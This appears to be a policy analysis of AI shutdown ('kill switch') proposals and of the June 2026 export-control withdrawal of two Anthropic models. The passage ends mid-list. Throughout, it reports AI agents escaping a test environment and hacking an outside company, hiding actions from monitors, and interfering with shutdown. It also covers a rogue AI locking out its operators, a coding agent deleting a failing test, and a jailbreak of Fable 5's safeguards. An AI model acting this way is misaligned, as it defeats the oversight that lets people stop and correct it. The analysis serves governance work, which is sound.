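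Politicians call the remedy a "kill switch", a phrase that covers four separate questions:

1. Can anyone stop the system? This is shutdown capability, which engineers have to build.
2. Who may order the stop? This is shutdown authority, which a legislature has to grant.
3. What must that person or body find before giving the order?
4. What counts as stopped?

A law can require a developer to be able to shut down its system without giving any official the power to order a shutdown. It can also grant that power where the technical means to carry out the order don't exist, which TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls "a declaration rather than a control".

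### The duty California dropped

California came close to requiring shutdown capability in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to write safety protocols before training, implement the means to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Large developers would have had to be able to shut their models down "fully", according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

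Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted regulation based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The experts he then convened published their final report in June 2025, which, according to eWeek, does not mention a kill switch.

SB 53 followed the experts' approach and relied on transparency. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed a weak substitute for the old shutdown duty. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but a developer that could not do so would have complied by saying so. SB 53 as enacted does not require a shutdown capability, though a developer that promises one in its published framework must keep that promise.

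### Who would need a switch under the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. It remains a proposal, and the text Lieu posted is a draft dated 13 July, ten days before introduction.

It applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, or a system built on one, and offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from these systems in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

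The AI company whose model underlies the hospital's triage tool would probably need a shutdown capability. The software firm that sells the tool also operates a system built on the model, but it is unlikely to earn $500 million from that system.

Both thresholds have weaknesses. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size costs less to train, so it could fall below the $100 million threshold and outside the law without being any safer. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that released its first model in March 2027 would stay outside the law until 2028, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill directs the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

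### What the company must be able to do

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical means to do four things:

- stop inference, the computation by which a model produces output
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
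- shut the technology down.

The company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The sponsors' announcement promises a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill says only that the Secretary "shall consider" requiring a graduated framework, so the Secretary could decide against it. The listed measures include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Much of this list matches the range of responses that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, and the bill uses their term "deployment corrections". The bill's measures would apply on evidence of a credible risk, before anything had gone wrong.

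The rule requiring a shutdown capability is due after 90 days, but the government's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until day 180. Companies might therefore have to maintain a shutdown capability for three months without official guidance on what a good one looks like.

### When the Secretary could order a stop

The emergency power has a later trigger than the graduated measures. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

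- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

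Only the second requires harm, so the Secretary could order a shutdown before an agent damages anything, for example after it hides its actions from a monitor.

The Secretary could not stop a model solely because of its capabilities. Some of the bill's supporters seem to expect otherwise. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", which describes the optional graduated framework better than the emergency clause. The sponsors also present the bill as an answer to the Commerce Department's use of export law in June 2026 to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The emergency clause would not have authorised an order in that case unless one of the models had also caused a covered incident.

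An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the company must act on it as soon as practicable. The company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded while the model ran), notify operators and users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary then verifies this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. Because the bill requires the model to be preserved rather than deleted, investigators can study it and the company can restart it later, but somebody could also steal the copy.

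The company can petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company must file by noon on Wednesday, and the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to decide. If the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the petition is denied. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. A company with a good case would therefore probably lose a week of business, and perhaps much more.

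Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency clause. The next subsection weakens these penalties considerably by exempting violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed on the day of an order could argue that it had just discovered a defect and had 30 days to fix it. Fines for those 30 days could otherwise total $600 million. The bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch beforehand, so a defect might first be discovered during an emergency. Congress could fix this by limiting the grace period to defects that the company finds in its own tests.

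### Whether the bill covers the attack that prompted it

The sponsors name the Hugging Face attack as the other event behind the bill. That attack began during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

Whether the exemption applies depends on what "outside" means. If it means outside the testing period, everything the agents did while OpenAI was testing them is exempt, including the break-in at another company. If it means outside the test environment, the exemption ended when the agents got out of the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in. The definition of red-teaming supports the second reading because it requires a controlled environment. However, "other structured testing" is undefined, and OpenAI's evaluation was certainly structured.

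The exclusion sensibly keeps successful tests from counting as reportable incidents, since testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or deceiving a monitor. That reason does not apply to a break-in at an outside company, so the second reading is better, though a company facing fines of $20 million a day would still argue for the first. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as conduct in a test affects a person or computer outside the test.

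Most of the attack came from a model that OpenAI had never released, and it is also unclear whether the bill covers such models. The definition of a covered company refers to offering "such technology" to others and earning revenue from it. On a narrow reading, a company is covered only for the models it sells. On a broader one, a company that qualifies through one product needs a shutdown switch for every model above the compute threshold. The broader reading fits the bill's aim, but the text doesn't require it.

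### California's second attempt

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, asked the state's Government Operations Agency for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law. One would require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. Another would widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss of control. The order cites agents that defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

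*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the agency's recommendations, released on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Lost Coast Outpost (2026) adds, in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch*, that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

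The verification requirement is the main advantage over H.R. 9917, because an outsider would check the switch before anyone needed it. The value of that check depends on the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. To address this, the recommendations propose state licences for auditors and suggest that officials, not AI companies, might assign the evaluations.

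None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### A court's finding of imminent catastrophe

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model's release or use. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would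 let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, DC, would decide.

California's SB 53 uses the same figures to identify the risks a developer must plan for, which must also be "foreseeable and material". In Anthropic's draft, they are the minimum for government intervention, and the risk has to be imminent. A danger large enough to require a safety plan in California might therefore be too remote for a federal judge to act on.

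The judge would rely on evidence from evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and arguably makes it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim would be true if the court procedure replaced the government's existing powers, since the Commerce Department stopped two models in June by its own order. The draft would also override some state AI laws. If those included laws on shutdown orders, California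 could not use the power it is now considering. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite part of the text.

There is still a reasonable case for involving a judge. An official who can stop a company's main product without presenting evidence to anyone can also use that power to punish the company. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the United States already has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. Anthropic's draft at least supplies a standard, but its weakness is the burden of proof, because the government would have to show that something unprecedented was about to happen. A judge could instead approve a short suspension on preliminary evidence and require full proof for a longer one.

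Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the SAFE AI Act, which three US representatives outlined on 19 November, would include emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

| Proposal | Duty to be able to stop the model | Who may order a stop | Required finding | What an order covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, above the two thresholds | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Inference, access or the whole system |
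| California's recommendations | Yes, with independent verification | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Immediate shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | A judge, at the government's request | Imminent risk of mass harm from one of three sources | Release or use |
| SAFE AI Act outline | None reported | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | The dangerous model |

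Three hypothetical cases show how these shutdown powers differ. In the first, testers find that a released model can write attacks on hospital networks, but nobody has yet used it that way. The Secretary could not issue an order under H.R. 9917. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge that a mass-casualty attack was imminent. In the second, an agent conceals its actions from its developer's monitor while doing ordinary office work. H.R. 9917 would allow an order, but Anthropic's draft would allow one only if the evasion threatened harm on the required scale. In the third, a model's unintended behaviour in medical software causes twelve deaths. H.R. 9917 would allow an order. Anthropic's draft probably would not, because faulty medical advice is not one of the three sources of risk it covers. California could act in any of these cases only if the company refused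 to act and the legislature defined "emergency" broadly enough.

China's Interim Measures also contain a duty to stop, but it applies to unlawful content, not to a model that has escaped its operator. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

### What counts as stopped

Suppose an agent breaks into another company's network, rents a server, and starts an ordinary program there that copies the company's files every few minutes. An hour later, the agent's developer stops all inference. The developer can truthfully confirm to the Secretary that the model has stopped, but the theft continues because the program doesn't need AI to run.

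A "stopped" model could be one that customers can no longer access, one that no longer produces output, or one for which everything it started has also ended. H.R. 9917 treats ending access and stopping inference as separate capabilities, which is useful because a developer can cut off every customer and still run the model internally. The bill does not address what the model leaves behind on other people's machines.

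*AI Kill Switches*, a CSET briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), describes interventions at several levels, from software to networks and hardware. Each level has an owner who can carry out the stop, and that owner may not be the developer. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. To stop the file-copying program, someone would have to reach the company that rented out the server. An emergency order under H.R. 9917 binds only the covered company behind the model, so the Secretary would need another legal basis to compel the server company or would have to ask for its help.

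To issue a good order, an official needs to know where the incident originates, what least disruptive measure will end it, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking access may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. These questions are hard to answer for the first time during an attack. Bureau of AI recommends that companies answer them in advance for each important system, documenting who can disable it, how long that takes and what breaks as a result, and rehearse the procedure.

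In controlled tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A developer should therefore place the shutdown switch where the model can't access it and test the switch on the model itself.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

Suppose an agent takes one action a second. A delay of *d* seconds then allows *d* actions, and the periods in the various rules and proposals compare as follows:

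| Delay | Length | Actions at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal halt, once someone orders it | 35 seconds | 35 |
| SB 53 report when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 86,400 |
| California's proposed reporting deadline | 48 hours | 172,800 |
| Evaluator's report in Anthropic's draft | 72 hours | 259,200 |
| Ordinary SB 53 report; report under the AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 1,296,000 |

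A developer that notices an agent is dangerous can stop it immediately and file the report later, and most would. The reporting deadline matters when the developer does not want to stop the agent or fails to see that it is dangerous. The government then needs to know what is happening before it can order a shutdown, and the developer has little reason to report early.

The total delay is the time taken to notice the problem, report it, decide whether to order a halt, and carry it out. Suppose a company takes two days to notice that its agent is acting against instructions, but thinks the matter is minor and reports it 15 days later, at the deadline. The Secretary takes one more day to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds. At one action per second, the agent takes 1,555,235 actions in that time. Cutting the halt to one second would prevent 34 of them, while cutting the reporting deadline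 from 15 days to 48 hours would prevent 1,123,200.

The count gives every action equal weight. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, but a few could be enough to send a payment or delete a database, so even 35 may be too many. Still, the calculation suggests that legislators who want faster shutdowns should focus on detection and reporting. California's recommendations do this better than H.R. 9917, though their 48-hour window would not help with an agent that nobody is monitoring.

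### The case for a switch and the objections

Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions, and that people need a reliable way to stop it. His announcement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but not that voters would agree on who should use the capability or when.

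In the same announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, most developers will build good shutdown controls without being required to. The case for a law then rests on the few who don't, and on emergencies in which a company's interest in keeping its product running conflicts with everyone else's safety.

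Critics worry that a shutdown switch would attract attackers. Someone who gained control of it could disable a model that thousands of businesses use, or threaten to. In 2024, Slashdot reported on a proposal for chips that would slow down or stop working unless a regulator periodically renewed their digital licence. The proposal warned that criminals might exploit such a mechanism if its makers implemented it badly.

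This objection is strong against a remote switch in every chip but much weaker against H.R. 9917. Under the bill, the Secretary sends an order and the company's own staff carry it out, so the government holds no switch that a hacker could steal. Developers of hosted models can already cut off their customers, and the bill would mostly require them to keep that ability. Someone could still forge an order, but a company could reduce that risk by requiring two people to confirm each order through a separate channel. This would delay a shutdown by a few minutes, and an agent that takes one action a second would take 60 more actions in each minute of delay.

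A more serious objection is that a shutdown could harm the people who depend on the model. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that kill switches would bring new dangers to critical infrastructure, and favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. If the Secretary stopped the model behind the triage tool, every hospital using the tool would lose it at the same moment.

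H.R. 9917 only partly addresses the harm that a shutdown could cause. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capability, and may require companies to plan for backups. But the emergency clause measures proportionality only against the incident and does not mention the harm from stopping the system. Congress should add that harm to the test and make the backup plans compulsory. The critics' remedies would also help, since a resilient hospital can go without a tool for a day. A shutdown capability would still be needed, because testing and secure design sometimes fail.

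The same opinion piece describes a hypothetical rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its operators. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless. A shutdown at Feldgoise and colleagues' lower levels could still work, since a technician can disconnect a chip or cut the power without logging in. These methods are less precise, because they may also stop other customers' work running on the same chips.

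Other critics object to vague triggers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Parts of H.R. 9917 deserve this criticism. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and its examples do not limit the definition. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to finish its task arguably meets this definition. Developers could therefore have to report thousands of trivial events, and an official looking for a pretext could usually find one quickly.

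A precise trigger, such as ten deaths, is easy to verify but permits action only after the harm has occurred. Matching the trigger to the severity of the measure, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, is better. An official could order a slowdown or the suspension of one capability on fairly thin evidence, but for a few days at most. Shutting down the whole model would require either serious harm or a specific finding, such as that the system had disabled its monitor. H.R. 9917 contains most of the elements of this approach, but it makes graduated measures optional and ties every emergency order to the same list of incidents.

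The hardest objection to answer is that no order to a developer can stop open weights that other people have downloaded. As TechRound points out, a capability may already be "out in the wild" by the time a government acts. H.R. 9917 does little about this, since it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar means and earn $500 million from it. A developer that only published its weights would probably not need a shutdown capability, although its model would be the hardest to stop. The bill lets the Secretary consider how a company releases its weights when updating the definitions, but a wider definition would still not stop copies that others already have.

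Stopping the developer's own service would still help in many incidents, because criminals and runaway agents often depend on it for computing power. To stop a copy that someone runs elsewhere, officials would have to rely on cloud companies and network operators. H.R. 9917 does not require those companies to help unless they meet its thresholds themselves.

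## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

No American law expressly allows an official to switch off an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline worldwide within hours by requiring an export licence for them.

Anthropic had released both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

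### The shutdown on 12 June

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The next day went as follows, in Washington time:

- **About 1 p.m.** Officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
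- **5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could have either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.
- **About 10 p.m.** Users lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic had less than a day's warning by both sides' accounts, but they disagree about how much. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person close to Anthropic says officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon.

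Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the letter's legal reason was a risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter gave few facts and did not explain why these two models posed such a risk. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the real concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5.

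Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Lutnick apparently wanted this result. He replied "That's the point" when Amodei objected on a call that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

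### The disputed weakness

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The company therefore considered the jailbreak minor, unlike a "universal" one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

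*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a much more serious account from David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the technique produced in Amazon's tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question any defender would ask. However, Anthropic gave her the report, and Anthropic itself ran the tests of other models. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt it had "proof", but it is not publicly known what that proof was.

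The technique may have been dangerous even though the demonstration was harmless. The safeguards existed to keep users away from abilities that only the underlying model had, and a gap that exposed a trivial flaw might later have exposed a serious one. thezvi suggests settling this by giving people unfamiliar, unpatched code and comparing what they can do with the jailbroken Fable 5 and with weaker models. If Fable 5 gave them no advantage, the government's main reason for the shutdown would no longer hold.

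### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

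The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted the users more than the safeguards, but such trust is hard to reconcile with the original withdrawal order, which cut off all of Mythos 5's vetted partners after a report about a different product.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

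### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses such letters to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but never this broadly.

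Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The regulation is an awkward basis for the order, which also covered Canadians.

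Both grounds require an export. This would have been easy to establish if Anthropic had sent the model's weights to a laboratory in Paris, but it is harder when a user in Paris sends a question to a server and receives an answer, because the weights don't move. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce would have to rely on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country.

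Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling:

1. **The weights.** They fit export law best, but a control on them would reach only those foreign employees of Anthropic who handle them, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
2. **Particular outputs.** An answer that helps someone develop a controlled cyberweapon could itself count as "technology". This theory covers dangerous answers but not help with a cover letter.
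3. **Any access to the running model.** This is what the letter required Anthropic to stop, and it has the weakest legal support.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model does not "release" it, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. But the export regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release when the regulations don't treat sharing object code as one.

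BIS's past advice also weakens its position. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have widely taken to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt. On balance, the critics' reading of the law is more convincing as applied to ordinary users.

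A court may never decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The company called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), although it could have used Fable 5 for only about three days.

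### The six questions applied to the order

| Question | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to act? | Commerce, by granting or refusing licences | Anthropic, which alone could switch the models off |
| On what object? | Foreign persons' access to two models | Everyone's access to two models |
| On what trigger? | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 |
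| By what act? | A licence requirement | A complete suspension |
| How fast? | Immediately, until further notice | Under five hours to shut down; 18 days until the order ended |
| Who checks? | Commerce | Commerce, with no interagency review |

The two columns differ so much because the order came from trade law rather than an AI governance framework. Digital Policy Alert classifies it as an export ban, under international trade. President Trump's executive order on AI, signed ten days earlier, provided only for voluntary testing before release. The European Commission, by contrast, has an express power to request a model's recall.

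Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, finds that export law was the only American power ready to use. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is meant for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act on a drug. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, so the order did too.

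Most checks on the order came after it was issued. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and referred members to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order treated as inadequate safeguards that the government's own testers considered strong, though strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

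### For and against the order

The government's case is that it had a credible warning about a very capable model and asked the company to act, but the company refused. Officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Waiting is also particularly risky with hacking tools, because fixing the model doesn't remove an attacker who has already broken into a network. Even thezvi, who considers the jailbreak claim baseless, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued. A short voluntary pause would probably have harmed the company less than the 18-day withdrawal did.

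Critics' first objection is that nobody outside the government knew the standard for restricting a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two possible standards. The government could act when a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. This keeps restrictions rare, but proof may come too late. It could instead act whenever a model has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. That standard is easier to administer and could cover almost any frontier model.

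The June order is difficult to justify under either trigger on the public facts. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, Fable 5 added no new capability, and if the capability alone was enough to justify the order, those models should have faced the same one. The government's best answer is that it was worried about the Mythos-level abilities behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached that level. But the official stated this standard in a press interview after the shutdown, too late for Anthropic to plan for it.

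In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. Two of them, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, also sponsor AI bills that would give the government clearer powers.

The second objection is that defenders lost a tool. Partner companies were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. According to Semafor, American officials had worried that some partners were too closely linked to China, apparently with a South Korean telecoms provider in mind, but the order stopped this work for every partner. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

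Allies also lost access. Christakis criticises a way of sorting users that counted a French engineer protecting a power grid as a "foreign person" but not an American criminal. He rejects the claim, common in Europe at the time, that Washington had used a kill switch against its allies, because Americans lost the models as well. His argument fits the first two weeks better than the last four days, when American institutions were getting Mythos 5 back and foreign partners were still waiting. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China.

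In the CSIS column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, former export-control official William Reinsch warns that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. A hospital in Lyon whose triage tool ran on Fable 5 might well consider an inferior model safer if nobody in Washington could withdraw it. Reinsch doesn't think loose controls work either, because some exports always reach the wrong hands.

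The order may also have made a voluntary system nearly compulsory. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary route. This may make developers more careful, but it may also make them less open with the government about weaknesses they find, a danger that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress raised in Nolan's report.

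### Between inaction and shutdown

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent agency with a range of remedies. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in the risk of misuse would mean narrower access and more logging. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could restrict the model temporarily. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. The agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours. It could then impose a temporary order, and would have to issue a full written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and companies could go to court.

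This would have helped in June mainly by having someone other than Amazon, Anthropic or the White House decide how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's account supports a patch and Sacks's supports an emergency order, so the range of remedies is useful only once someone has established the facts. Rasser wants to build on CAISI, which has about 30 staff. He argues it could still work quickly because it would have tested the model before release and would need to check only one new claim.

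Seventy-two hours is a long time if the danger is real, but a temporary restriction could apply during that period. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sent requests that the new classifier blocked to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It could have diverted a much wider range of programming requests in the same way on 12 June, while translators and lawyers kept using Fable 5. Programmers would have had a less capable model for a weekend, but the government would have had time to examine Amazon's report.

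Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. With an agreed scale, both sides could have argued about severity instead of the word "jailbreak". However, the first criterion gives a low score whenever other models can do the same thing, which builds Anthropic's side of the June dispute into the scale. Companies that sell these models have an interest in that choice, so the government should make it publicly before adopting the scale.

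Existing export law would allow a smaller reform. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category for newly sensitive items and state the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know before release whether they needed a licence. The control would still apply only to exports, so Commerce would again have to show that answering a prompt is an export.

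## Whether the requirements share a principle

Article 20 of the AI Act and the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 can both stop an AI system from being used. But the article applies when a system breaks a product rule, whereas the order was meant to keep foreigners from accessing two models, so their similar effects do not show that they share a principle. Nearly all the frameworks provide for monitoring AI systems and intervening when something goes wrong, but they may share only the terms they use.

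Whether the requirements share a principle or only common wording matters when an unforeseen case comes up. A shared principle would help a court or a company fill the gap, much as the duty of care does in negligence law, whereas each would have to guess if the requirements shared only wording.

### What a common principle would have to do

It is easy to write a sentence that every framework could accept, such as "AI should stay safe and under control". To count as a common principle, an idea has to meet three conditions:

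1. **It explains the separate duties.** Someone who knew the principle but had never read the texts could predict roughly what they require.
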